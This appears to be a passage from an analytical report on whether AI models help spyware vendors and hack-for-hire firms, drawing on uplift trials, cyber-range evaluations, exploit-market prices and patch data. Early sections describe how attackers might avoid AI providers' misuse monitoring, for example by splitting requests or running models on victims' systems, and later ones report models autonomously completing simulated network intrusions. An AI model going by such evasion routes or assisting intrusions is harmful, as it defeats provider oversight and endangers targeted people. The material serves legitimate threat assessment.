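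The term "intent" is also hard to apply to a business that attacks whomever its clients choose. The NCSC's 2024 forecast rated the intent of companies selling to states as high, the same as for the most capable states, and that of less-skilled hackers for hire as opportunistic. A firm will keep attacking a target for as long as someone pays, as an activist might out of conviction, but it will then move on to an unrelated job, such as a divorce case. If intent is what now distinguishes attackers, a firm's client list is a better guide to the danger it poses than the quality of its engineers.

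### What the missing firms might mean

The published cases are a poor sample of how attackers use AI, and Anthropic warns that its own are not typical. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers most commonly use models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. If an exploit developer asked a model to explain an error message, for example, no provider would write a case study about it.

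A provider also sees only what happens on its own platform. Google could tell that criminals had used a model to develop their zero-day, but could not tell which model. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China run AI on their victims' computing systems, which leaves outsiders less to monitor. The NCSC says that cheap open models and illegal resellers of AI access contributed heavily to the recent attacks. A firm that used any of these methods could use AI every day without its name appearing in the model maker's records.

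Investigators are also more likely to catch careless attackers. Google says today's agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the NCSC finds them noisy and easy to detect. The FBI has warned that attackers have used one of them since at least August 2026 against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. A spyware vendor has little reason to use such a noisy tool against a client's target. This would keep vendors out of the published cases, but it also suggests they gain less than other attackers from this use of AI.

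Anthropic caught the Russian group even though it took great care to avoid detection. But the group ran most of an operation through Claude, from phishing to sorting stolen data, which gave Anthropic a lot to notice. A vendor could instead ask for help with one small piece of code at a time. Catching one group also doesn't show how many equally careful ones escaped.

Some experts think every group of attackers is probably using AI. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers' operations have benefited too. This is an assumption, but programmers of every kind now use AI, and it would be strange if spyware developers didn't. It is more doubtful that AI helps them in ways that matter to their victims.

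A low number of cases is weak evidence of low use, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 criminal groups and 20 commercial firms use the same model for hacking. If the provider catches half of the criminal groups and one in 20 of the firms, it will have ten criminal cases and one commercial case. It would have the same number of each if only two firms were using the model and it caught half of the firms as well.

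Providers could learn how to interpret the lack of vendor cases by measuring their detection rates. They could hire experienced exploit developers and phishing specialists to do realistic, authorised work through ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and see how many of these specialists the team notices. If the team noticed most of them, the lack of cases would suggest that vendors rarely use hosted models for this work, but it would mean very little if the team missed nearly all of them.

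Providers could also search their customer and payment records for the hundreds of companies, investors and individuals that the Atlantic Council has listed in the spyware market. Meta found accounts that Candiru was using to test its spyware, so even secretive firms leave traces on ordinary platforms. Finding no match would be less informative than finding one, because a firm can sign up through a front company or a freelancer.

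It would help to know how each investigation began. Anthropic says it found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. If most cases involving commercial firms started with outside tips, the provider's own monitoring would probably be missing others. Providers could publish how all their cases began, and how many banned accounts they could not attribute to anybody, without revealing how their detection works.

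Evidence from victims would not depend on what AI providers can see. Researchers who recover a vendor's spyware or a hack-for-hire firm's phishing messages could look for signs of AI, as Google did with the criminals' zero-day. Clear signs would be evidence that the firm used AI, but finding none would reveal little, because a careful developer can delete the wordy comments a model leaves in code within minutes.

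The best evidence would come from inside a firm, like the leaked files and court records that exposed the hack-for-hire business. Similar records from the past two years could show which models a firm used and whether it hired fewer people or took on more clients as a result. They would also cover models the firm ran on its own computers, which no provider can monitor.

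## How much does AI add to an expert's work, and how much to a beginner's?

To measure uplift, researchers need to know what the same people would have done without AI. Randomised trials are the best way to find out. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model and set both groups the same tasks. If the group with the model does better by more than luck would explain, the model is probably the reason. But trials take months, during which newer models come out, and the volunteers usually attack practice systems that nobody is defending.

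Researchers can also have a model attack a practice system without human help. The test is quick to repeat with each new model and shows what someone could achieve by giving the model a goal and waiting. But it measures uplift only indirectly. The model's success rate is a reasonable estimate of uplift for a beginner who could not have done the task at all. An expert who would have succeeded anyway saves only time or money. An expert steering the model might also achieve something that neither could alone, which the test would miss.

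Real attacks involve real victims and defences, but investigators have to guess what the attacker would have done without AI. Anthropic judges AI's contribution by speed (how quickly an operation moves), scale (how many targets it covers) and depth (roughly how far the attacker gets into systems and subjects they don't know). In one of Anthropic's cases, a data thief downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. An existing tool that doesn't need AI did the searching, so it isn't clear how much of the scale came from Claude.

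A spyware vendor has little use for scale. It would gain from speed when a patch breaks its product, and from depth when it needs a flaw in a part of the phone its engineers don't know well. Hack-for-hire firms would gain mostly from speed and scale, since phishing rarely calls for deep technical knowledge.

Official evidence that AI makes attackers faster and lets them work at a larger scale is stronger than evidence that it makes them more capable. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, efficiency and scale, but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Martin reported that the agency also said the tools used in the recent AI-assisted attacks gave a typical attacker no new capability.

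### What beginners gained in trials

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial. RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran the trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks on computer systems. None were expert attackers. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, in some cases in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

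Participants in the trial tried to carry out three attacks from start to finish. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

A rough calculation shows why. If the 157 people had divided evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. The margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size can reach 22 percentage points either way, so a gain of 18 points falls within it. The evidence that novices gained more than technical people is weaker still, because the gap was only 13 points and the margin on that comparison can reach about 31.

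The harder attacks are little use for measuring uplift. If nobody in either group can complete a task, both groups get the same result, even if AI helped people get much further than they would have without it.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. This uplift matters because AI might increase the number of people who attempt an attack as well as their chances of success. A trial doesn't measure the effect on the number of attackers, because everyone in it has already agreed to try.

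Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would raise the AI group's average time, and the true gain in speed would be larger than measured.

The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of the people refused needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people gain from models that sometimes refuse to help. People using a model without safeguards might gain more, although better answers would not necessarily have enabled novices to complete the hardest attacks.

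AI can also help beginners defend against attacks. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) studied 58 people, of whom 34 tried to recognise phishing emails and 24 tried to detect intrusions. With a language model's help, the phishing group raised fewer false alarms and the intrusion group missed fewer intrusions. Fewer false alarms mostly save time. Hack-for-hire firms could lose some of what they gain from writing better phishing emails, but only if people who routinely asked a model about suspicious messages also missed fewer real attacks.

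### What experts gained

None of these trials tested professional exploit developers, on whom spyware vendors and exploit brokers depend. The nearest substitute is a study of reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. Exploit developers do a lot of this because software makers often keep their source code private.

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a study of 24 novices and 24 self-described experts by researchers in the United States, Italy and France. Each participant solved one challenge with a language model and one without, so the researchers could compare the same person's results with and without help. Their tool worked with several models, including GPT-4o, and could summarise code, rename parts of it, recognise well-known algorithms and look for flaws.

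With the model, novices understood the programs about 98% faster, which brought them up to the experts' speed. The experts did not get significantly faster overall. They recognised well-known algorithms two to three times faster, but often spent the time saved on the unusual parts of the program. This could still help a spyware vendor, since those parts may contain an undiscovered flaw.

In about 20% of sessions, the model also misled participants into pursuing a false idea, such as a flaw that did not exist, and some spent up to twice as long on it. Experts were among those most affected. Flaw-finding was the only feature whose use was associated with worse understanding, although people who were already confused may have used it more.

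These results are weaker evidence about experts than they might appear. With only 24 experts, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate gain. The experts also classified themselves as such, which is a loose standard, and the challenges were probably much easier than finding a new flaw in a current phone. The study also used older models, whose attempts at finding flaws misled people, and flaw-finding is one of the abilities that have improved most since.

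EURECOM compares its findings with a trial by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower when they could use early-2025 AI tools. They lost much of that time checking and correcting what the tools had written. METR's trial was about ordinary programming, but an exploit developer would also have to check a model's work, and mistakes could do more damage if they alerted a target.

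*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents at finding weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of the researchers' own agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The agents were good at searching systematically and at working on many machines at once, but they reported more weaknesses that weren't real and struggled with graphical interfaces. The study compared people with agents, so it doesn't show how much better a professional would do with an agent's help.

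Experts are hard to recruit for studies of how much AI adds to their work. Of the 41 people in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), 34 were undergraduates and three counted as experts. Hiring 157 professional testers for a day at $60 an hour would cost about $75,000. Exploit developers might well charge more, and their employers have little reason to let outsiders study them.

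### What models can do alone

The RAND trial was out of date within months. Its participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. In April 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer, on the same challenges. It solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

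If this result holds for real novices, then in eight months AI went from giving them almost no help on the harder challenges to letting them complete almost all of them. But RAND did not repeat the trial with volunteers, and Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people would still find Claude Code daunting to install. One model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so it did not do all of the work itself.

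AI models are changing so quickly that it is hard to rely on trials. AISI measures models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete alone, where length is the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown about tenfold between August 2025 and December 2026, and some newer models have been ahead of the trend.

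AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could have been from about 7% to 65%. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

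Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models RAND used, completed an average of 16 steps. RAND's hardest challenges, which almost none of the volunteers had solved, were therefore much easier than taking over even a poorly defended network. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second range, which simulated industrial systems. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later completed both ranges.

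AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research and has many of the protections that security experts recommend. Earlier ranges had a weakness built in for models to find, but AISI didn't deliberately put any in this one.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the cyber range in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

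GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twenty hours of a professional tester's time on the easier range would cost $1,200 at the rate Lin and colleagues give. $168 would have been cheap even for BellTroX, which paid very low wages. At these prices, the cost of running a model is unlikely to stop any commercial firm.

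The models also did original research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This research is better evidence of the models' technical depth than a fast theft of badly protected data, because it suggests a beginner could use them to get results that require technical knowledge the beginner lacks.

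The simulated attack was easier than a real one in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and a mistake in the network's setup let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

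The network was also unusual because it was small and had no cloud services, no real users, and none of the old equipment that most organisations accumulate. A real network could therefore be either easier or harder to attack. For example, forgotten machines and careless employees give intruders more ways in, but cloud providers may have better defences than a small company could manage on its own.

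An attacker might also do better than the models did in the test, since Zorz notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Under similar conditions, the models' own results are a fair guide to how much they would add for beginners, most of whom would have had no chance against this network on their own. How much an expert would gain depends on how long the expert would have needed without AI, and no one has published how long Zero Energy takes a human.

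In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found clearer limits. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every test of finding and exploiting flaws as an individual task, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the older model, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both limits matter to spyware vendors, whose customers want to get into well-protected phones without anyone noticing.

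### The price of finding a flaw

Xint, which sells AI tools for finding software flaws, claims that the cost of finding one has fallen sharply. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven publicly available models on a critical zero-day in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best model from eight months earlier ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. Xint says models still could not find the flaw in May 2026, but that one found it for $43 in July and another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24 in September.

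Xint has a commercial interest in this claim, because it sells flaw-finding tools and customers are more likely to buy them if they think attackers can find flaws for a few dollars. The figures also cover only one flaw, and the same models might have taken much longer to find another. The trend is plausible, because AISI and RAND found similarly rapid progress, but $4 is not a general price for browser zero-days.

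Xint also knew there was a flaw to find, which an attacker wouldn't know. Suppose only one search in 100 leads to a real flaw. The 100 searches would cost only $424 in total. But if each of the other 99 produced a false lead that took a $60-an-hour professional one hour to dismiss, the attacker would also spend $5,940 on the expert's time, far more than on the model. Models that check their own findings by building a working demonstration could remove most of this expense.

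Xint argues that organisations should worry more about the "median attacker", who has an ordinary model and a credit card, than about laboratories that spend tens of thousands of dollars. This is reasonable for websites and business software, where one flaw may be enough to break in. It is less convincing for phones, since a typical attacker would not know how to build the rest of an exploit chain or whom to sell it to.

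### A beginner and an expert team

The attackers whose results AI improves most do not necessarily cause the most additional harm. In a hypothetical case, AI makes a beginner 20 times as likely to break in, raising the chance of success from 1% to 20%, but makes an expert team only 1.5 times as productive, raising its output from four exploit chains a year to six.

The extra harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the extra successes each one has, the number of people harmed by each success, and how badly each person is harmed. Suppose 1,000 beginners each make one attempt a year against one person. Suppose also that an expert team sells each exploit chain to five governments, and each government uses it on 20 people it could not otherwise have hacked.

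| | 1,000 beginners | One expert team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successes a year without AI | 10 break-ins | 4 exploit chains |
| Successes a year with AI | 200 break-ins | 6 exploit chains |
| Increase | 20 times | 1.5 times |
| Extra successes | 190 | 2 |
| People harmed by each success | 1 | 100 |
| Extra people harmed | 190 | 200 |

In this example, the expert team adds slightly more victims, although its improvement looks trivial next to the beginners'. Small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. If the governments already had a working chain, the two new chains might be spares and add no victims. If AI also led another 1,000 people to try, as RAND's finding about onboarding suggests it might, the beginners would have 400 successes a year and the number of extra victims would rise from 190 to 390.

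The ratio also depends on whether the researcher measures success in one attempt or across several. A beginner who makes ten independent attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success without AI and an 89% chance with it. That is a ninefold improvement, compared with twentyfold for a single attempt, although the model is equally useful in both cases. Because AI makes repeated attempts easier, the chance of eventual success may be a better measure than the chance of success in a single attempt.

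The severity of the harm is the hardest part to estimate, and people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about which result is worse. If each beginner attacked a shop with 10,000 customers, the 190 extra break-ins would expose the records of 1.9 million people, most of whom might suffer nothing worse than a cancelled bank card. The expert team's 200 victims might include a journalist who goes to prison or an informant who is killed.

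### Who gains most?

One view is that AI helps unskilled people most, because a model can explain to them what an expert already knows, and an agent can do the work without explaining it. The reverse-engineering study supports this view fairly well, since novices doubled their speed and experts did not improve significantly. RAND's trial supports it weakly. Its later test with Claude Code is stronger evidence, because a user with no hacking knowledge could apparently have solved every challenge.

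The opposing view is that AI helps most those who can check its output and put it to use. If a model suggests ten flaws and only one is real, a beginner may not know which, whereas an expert can quickly discard the rest and build an operation around the real one. The false leads in Lin and colleagues' test support this view, although experts can be fooled too, as the reverse-engineering study shows.

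Data from a hacking competition run by Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, also suggest that AI helps experienced people more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams were considerably more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Abdullahi, in *Hack the Box*, interprets the same data as showing that teams in the middle of the skill range benefited most.

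The competition was not a randomised trial. Teams registered as AI teams or human-only teams, and those able to connect an agent may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hack The Box counted 156 AI teams and 1,337 human-only teams at registration, and the comparison leaves out more than a quarter of these teams. The contest also took place in November 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now and probably needed more supervision.

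These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they involve tasks of different difficulty. If a model can complete a task alone, a beginner gets nearly the same result as an expert, and therefore gains more. If the task is slightly too hard for the model, an expert can supply the missing step and succeed, while a beginner still fails. If the task is far too hard, AI may save the expert some time on routine work but does not help the beginner.

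As models improve, skill matters little for a growing number of tasks. In 2025, it still mattered for RAND's harder challenges. By December 2026, it hardly mattered for taking over a small, well-designed network with no active defenders, at least if the attacker had an unrestricted model. This is another reason to expect hack-for-hire firms to lose their advantage over amateurs before spyware vendors do.

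Spyware vendors probably still work mostly on tasks that are a little too hard for a model to do alone. Their engineers can check a suspected flaw, combine it with others and keep the result hidden, so they could benefit greatly from a model that does only part of the job. Modest help could matter more to them than a lot of help does to a beginner, because an exploit chain with one exploit missing may be worth almost nothing to a customer.

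## Will AI give spyware vendors more exploits, or exploits that expire sooner?

A spyware vendor that uses AI to complete more exploit chains benefits only if those chains keep working long enough to sell. Apple and Google can use similar models to find the same flaws, and each patch may break a chain that a vendor was selling. AI could therefore leave vendors with more working exploits or with fewer.

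### The argument for more exploits

The Atlantic Council argued in May 2026 that AI will expand the industry by easing its shortage of talent. Only a handful of vendors can retain people who can find zero-days in a system like Apple's iOS. AI can now help at every stage, from scanning code for weaknesses to working out where a system is open to attack, so a vendor needs fewer such people. Existing vendors could then produce more, new ones could start with less money, and people outside the industry could operate the tools more easily. The Atlantic Council also expects sanctions to become somewhat less effective, and thinks governments might build their own tools and buy less from vendors.

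Recent laboratory results suggest that AI can do some of this expert work. Khandelwal (2026), in *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws*, reports that an internal Anthropic model found flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux and built working exploits from them. The Chrome exploit combined four flaws, and Anthropic says only a few specialist teams could do this kind of work before. It also says the model needed little human help, but has not detailed what people did at each step. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW took six days to build a three-flaw exploit chain for desktop Chrome, valued at $250,000, with help from a model that anyone can buy.

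None of these took over a phone remotely. Anthropic's Android exploit copied data from a locked phone, but the attacker had to have the phone in hand. The Safari exploit was closer to what a spyware customer wants, because it let a malicious web page read data from other sites where the user was signed in, such as email.

iVerify argues that AI has made it cheaper to find flaws in iOS but not to turn them into exploits, because the techniques for that are private. If so, AI helps the vendors who already know the techniques and does less for newcomers. Newcomers also need buyers. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an analysis of the exploit market, draws on interviews with Mark Dowd, an exploit developer whose former company served Five Eyes governments. Dowd said the company took new customers almost entirely through introductions from existing ones it trusted. A model can't provide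 those.

The Atlantic Council has weak evidence that AI will help outsiders operate the tools. It cites the spread of Coruna and DarkSword, but nobody has shown that AI made those kits easier to operate.

### The argument for shorter lives

None of the exploits in the Anthropic and XBOW tests still work on up-to-date software, because the developers have fixed the flaws. By October 2026, Anthropic had reported 62 serious flaws in Chrome that Google later fixed. An exploit broker or vendor might already have been using some of these flaws.

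Software makers are also searching their own products. Google fixed 433 flaws in a single Chrome update in July 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Google's own staff had reported 401 of them, but the other 32 were still nearly three times the previous year's total. Ellis describes a case in which Google's AI agent, Big Sleep, found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that Google believed attackers were preparing to exploit.

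An exploit's owner also loses if an unrelated researcher finds the same flaw and reports it. Ellis compares two 2017 estimates of how often this happens. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated from public disclosure records that somebody rediscovers 12.7% of flaws each year, or 21.9% for Android. RAND used a private collection of zero-days and got 5.76%.

Rediscovery at these rates threatens a chain more than a single exploit. If *r* is the yearly rate of rediscovery and the flaws are independent, the chance that nobody else finds any of the three flaws in a chain within a year is (1 − *r*)³. That is 84% at RAND's rate, 67% at the 12.7% rate and 48% at the Android rate. If AI doubled the 12.7% rate, the chance would fall to 42%. A second finder might keep the flaw secret, and the chain would then still work, but its owner would no longer be the only one who knew about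 that flaw.

Ellis expects that AI has raised these rates, but accepts that the most valuable exploits are missing from public records, so the increase for them is unknown. RAND also estimated that a privately held zero-day typically lasted about 6.9 years, which Ellis thinks is almost certainly too long for 2026.

Phone defences add to the problem. Google Cloud noted that as phone makers improved them, some attackers had to chain more flaws together, while others settled for less access. Apple spent five years developing Memory Integrity Enforcement, which protects against the memory errors that most phone exploits rely on. Apple tested it against three years of spyware exploit chains and concluded that it blocks most of the workable routes. However, Apple was judging its own product, and researchers have found ways around a related protection on Google's Pixel phones. Google has also been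 rewriting parts of Android in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. It found 223 of these errors in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024.

Attackers may still get through the strongest defences. In November 2026, a research team called Calif posted a video in which it claimed to run an exploit on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) notes that five days later, Calif had released no technical details and Apple had not responded.

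### Half-days

People in the exploit trade are already discussing how shorter-lived exploits would affect their business. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) proposes the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models examine heavily. Such a flaw still has value, but a buyer has to assume that somebody else will find it soon. It is therefore "halfway to n", or halfway to being an n-day, a publicly known flaw.

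Exploits were already hard to trade because a customer usually can't inspect one before paying, and it can lose its value during negotiations. d'Antoine describes new risks from AI. The customer may think its own AI could produce the same exploit, or a rival customer may already have it. If the finder used another company's model, that company may have learned about the flaw too. Supply could swing quickly between glut and shortage, depending on the product and on which models are available.

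D'Antoine's article also complicates the Atlantic Council's point about talent. According to d'Antoine, many of the best exploit researchers now work for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models, most naturally on the most popular software. Spyware vendors depend on flaws in the same software. Vendors may therefore remain short of talent while AI companies use some of that talent to find flaws that the software's makers then fix.

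d'Antoine writes for Margin Research, a New York security company that has a commercial interest in the subject. A firm in this business benefits if customers believe that exploits found by specialists are still worth buying and that it takes an expert to judge their risks. The half-day is also a proposed model of the market rather than a measurement of how long exploits last.

AI will probably shorten the life of exploits less than d'Antoine expects, because flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries in the public register of flaws. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and software makers can fix flaws without publishing an entry, but many findings had probably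 not been dealt with yet.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. The security company Sekoia described a campaign in November 2026 that used hacked websites to attack iPhones and Android phones, exploiting only flaws that already had patches. For a customer whose targets have old phones, an exploit can keep working for years after it stops being a zero-day.

Software makers might not run out of flaws to fix, either. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each new model uncovers flaws that earlier tools could not reach, and that the supply is finite but nowhere near exhausted. Spyware vendors would then always have flaws to find, provided they had models or people as good as the defenders'. Google's Francis deSouza (2026) is more hopeful about the long run in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*. DeSouza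 expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build these models into their work, but warns of a dangerous period before then.

### What Google has measured

The best data on discovery and exploitation come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September. These figures from the study are as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, and Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*:

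| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| High-risk flaws disclosed in a month | 131 (January 2026) | 350 (August 2026) |
| Flaws that attackers exploited, monthly average | 10.5 (2025) | 18 (January–August 2026) |
| Zero-days among them, monthly average | 8 (2025) | 11 (January–August 2026) |

Discovery has grown much faster than the known use of zero-days. Attackers exploited 7.5 more flaws a month than in 2025, but only three of those were zero-days. The rest were already public. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published attack code, which is easier than finding a new flaw. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

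The rise in zero-days also depends heavily on August, which had 22. In the first seven months of 2026, the average was nine or ten a month, hardly more than in 2025. August could be the start of a surge or just an unusual month.

The flaws that AI finds are more serious on average. Half of the flaws that Google considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Mascellino reports that Google attributes much of the difference to researchers' tendency to point AI agents at important systems. But attackers don't seem to favour these flaws. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws by mid-2026, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

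The Star reported in July that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase in 2026, which seems to conflict with Google's figures. The catalogue is a separate list, and the report came before the August spike in Google's figures, but the discrepancy is another reason to treat the rise with caution.

These totals combine software of every kind, so they are weak evidence about phones. Edge and security devices alone accounted for 14% of the flaws that attackers exploited. Google's 2025 zero-day count covers phones separately, but it mostly predates the models that made flaws so easy to find.

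Researchers have measured how many flaws people report and how many flaws attackers are known to use, but not how many exploit chains a spyware vendor has or how long each one works. The Atlantic Council and d'Antoine are both forecasting those last two numbers. Google could estimate lifetimes from the exploits it recovers, since the iOS versions an exploit can attack show roughly when it stopped working. If the exploits it caught in 2026 covered much shorter periods than older ones, that would be good evidence for the half-day.

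### What exploits cost in 2026

A change in supply might show up in prices sooner than in counts of attacks. If AI had made phone exploits plentiful, brokers should be offering less for them. If exploits were expiring sooner, the effect on prices would be harder to predict, because a shortage of working exploit chains would push prices up, but buyers would pay less for a chain they expected to break within months.

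TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiles brokers' price lists as of early 2026. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered the following amounts:

| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---:|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, zero-click chain | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million |
| Cisco or Fortinet edge device | $100,000 |

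Crowdfense's top offers for the two phone chains were the same in May 2026, when the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog checked them, as they were in 2024, according to Ellis. AI models improved greatly in that time. The stable prices suggest that phone chains are still scarce, although Crowdfense may not have updated its list. AISLE says broker prices have risen despite better tools, but Crowdfense raised its prices before the latest models were released.

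Advertised prices are a poor guide to what sellers get. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero has advertised up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain. Ellis contrasts this with the $1.3 million linked to the eight exploits that Peter Williams stole from Trenchant, an average of about $162,000 each. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because some of the eight were only parts of exploits, Williams was selling stolen goods, and the broker had promised more.

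Maor Shwartz, a former exploit broker, said in 2019 that buyers paid part of the price after checking that an exploit worked and the rest over three to six months. If a buyer stops paying when a patch appears, shorter exploit lifespans would first hurt the people who find flaws, and some of them might switch to legal work.

Hacking contests are more open about prices. Exploits for Google's Pixel 10 earned $560,000 in total at Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*). Skilled people can evidently still break into a new phone, though the organisers pass the flaws to the maker to fix. TrendAI, which runs the contest, estimates that brokers offer 20 to 40 times as much as contests do for phone exploit chains, and secrecy accounts for much of the difference.

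Criminal markets sell different kinds of exploits. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied exploit advertisements on underground sites between January and October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress for 15% (Antipov 2026, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*). Phones were not among the leading categories. If AI is producing cheap phone exploits, their owners aren't advertising them there, but someone with a working iPhone exploit chain would probably approach a broker privately.

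### Stock and lifetime

An invented example shows how faster discovery and shorter lives combine. Suppose a large vendor makes six exploit chains a year and each works for one year. On average, the vendor has six working chains:

*working chains = chains made per year × years each one lasts*

If a vendor makes six exploit chains a year and each lasts a year, it has six working chains at any time. If AI doubles its output but halves the life of each chain, the vendor makes 12 a year that last six months each, and it still has six. If AI instead cuts the lifetime to a third, or four months, the vendor has only four. The stock grows only if output rises by a larger factor than lifetime falls.

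The vendor now has to make twice as many chains to keep the same stock, so it is worse off unless AI has also halved the cost of making each one. Keeping chains working costs money too. Ellis imagines a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year. For the hardest targets, Ellis thinks maintenance exceeds the original cost within 12 to 18 months. AI could make maintenance cheaper, but chains will need more of it if makers change their software more often.

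Customers care less about a vendor's average stock of working chains, *S*, than about whether it always has at least one. If chains appear and break at random and independently, the vendor has none for a share e^(−*S*) of the time. The table also includes a small vendor that makes one chain a year without AI and two with it.

| Vendor | Chains a year | Life of each | Average stock | Time with no working chain |
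|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large, without AI | 6 | 12 months | 6 | 0.2% |
| Large, AI halves lifetime | 12 | 6 months | 6 | 0.2% |
| Large, AI cuts lifetime to a third | 12 | 4 months | 4 | 1.8% |
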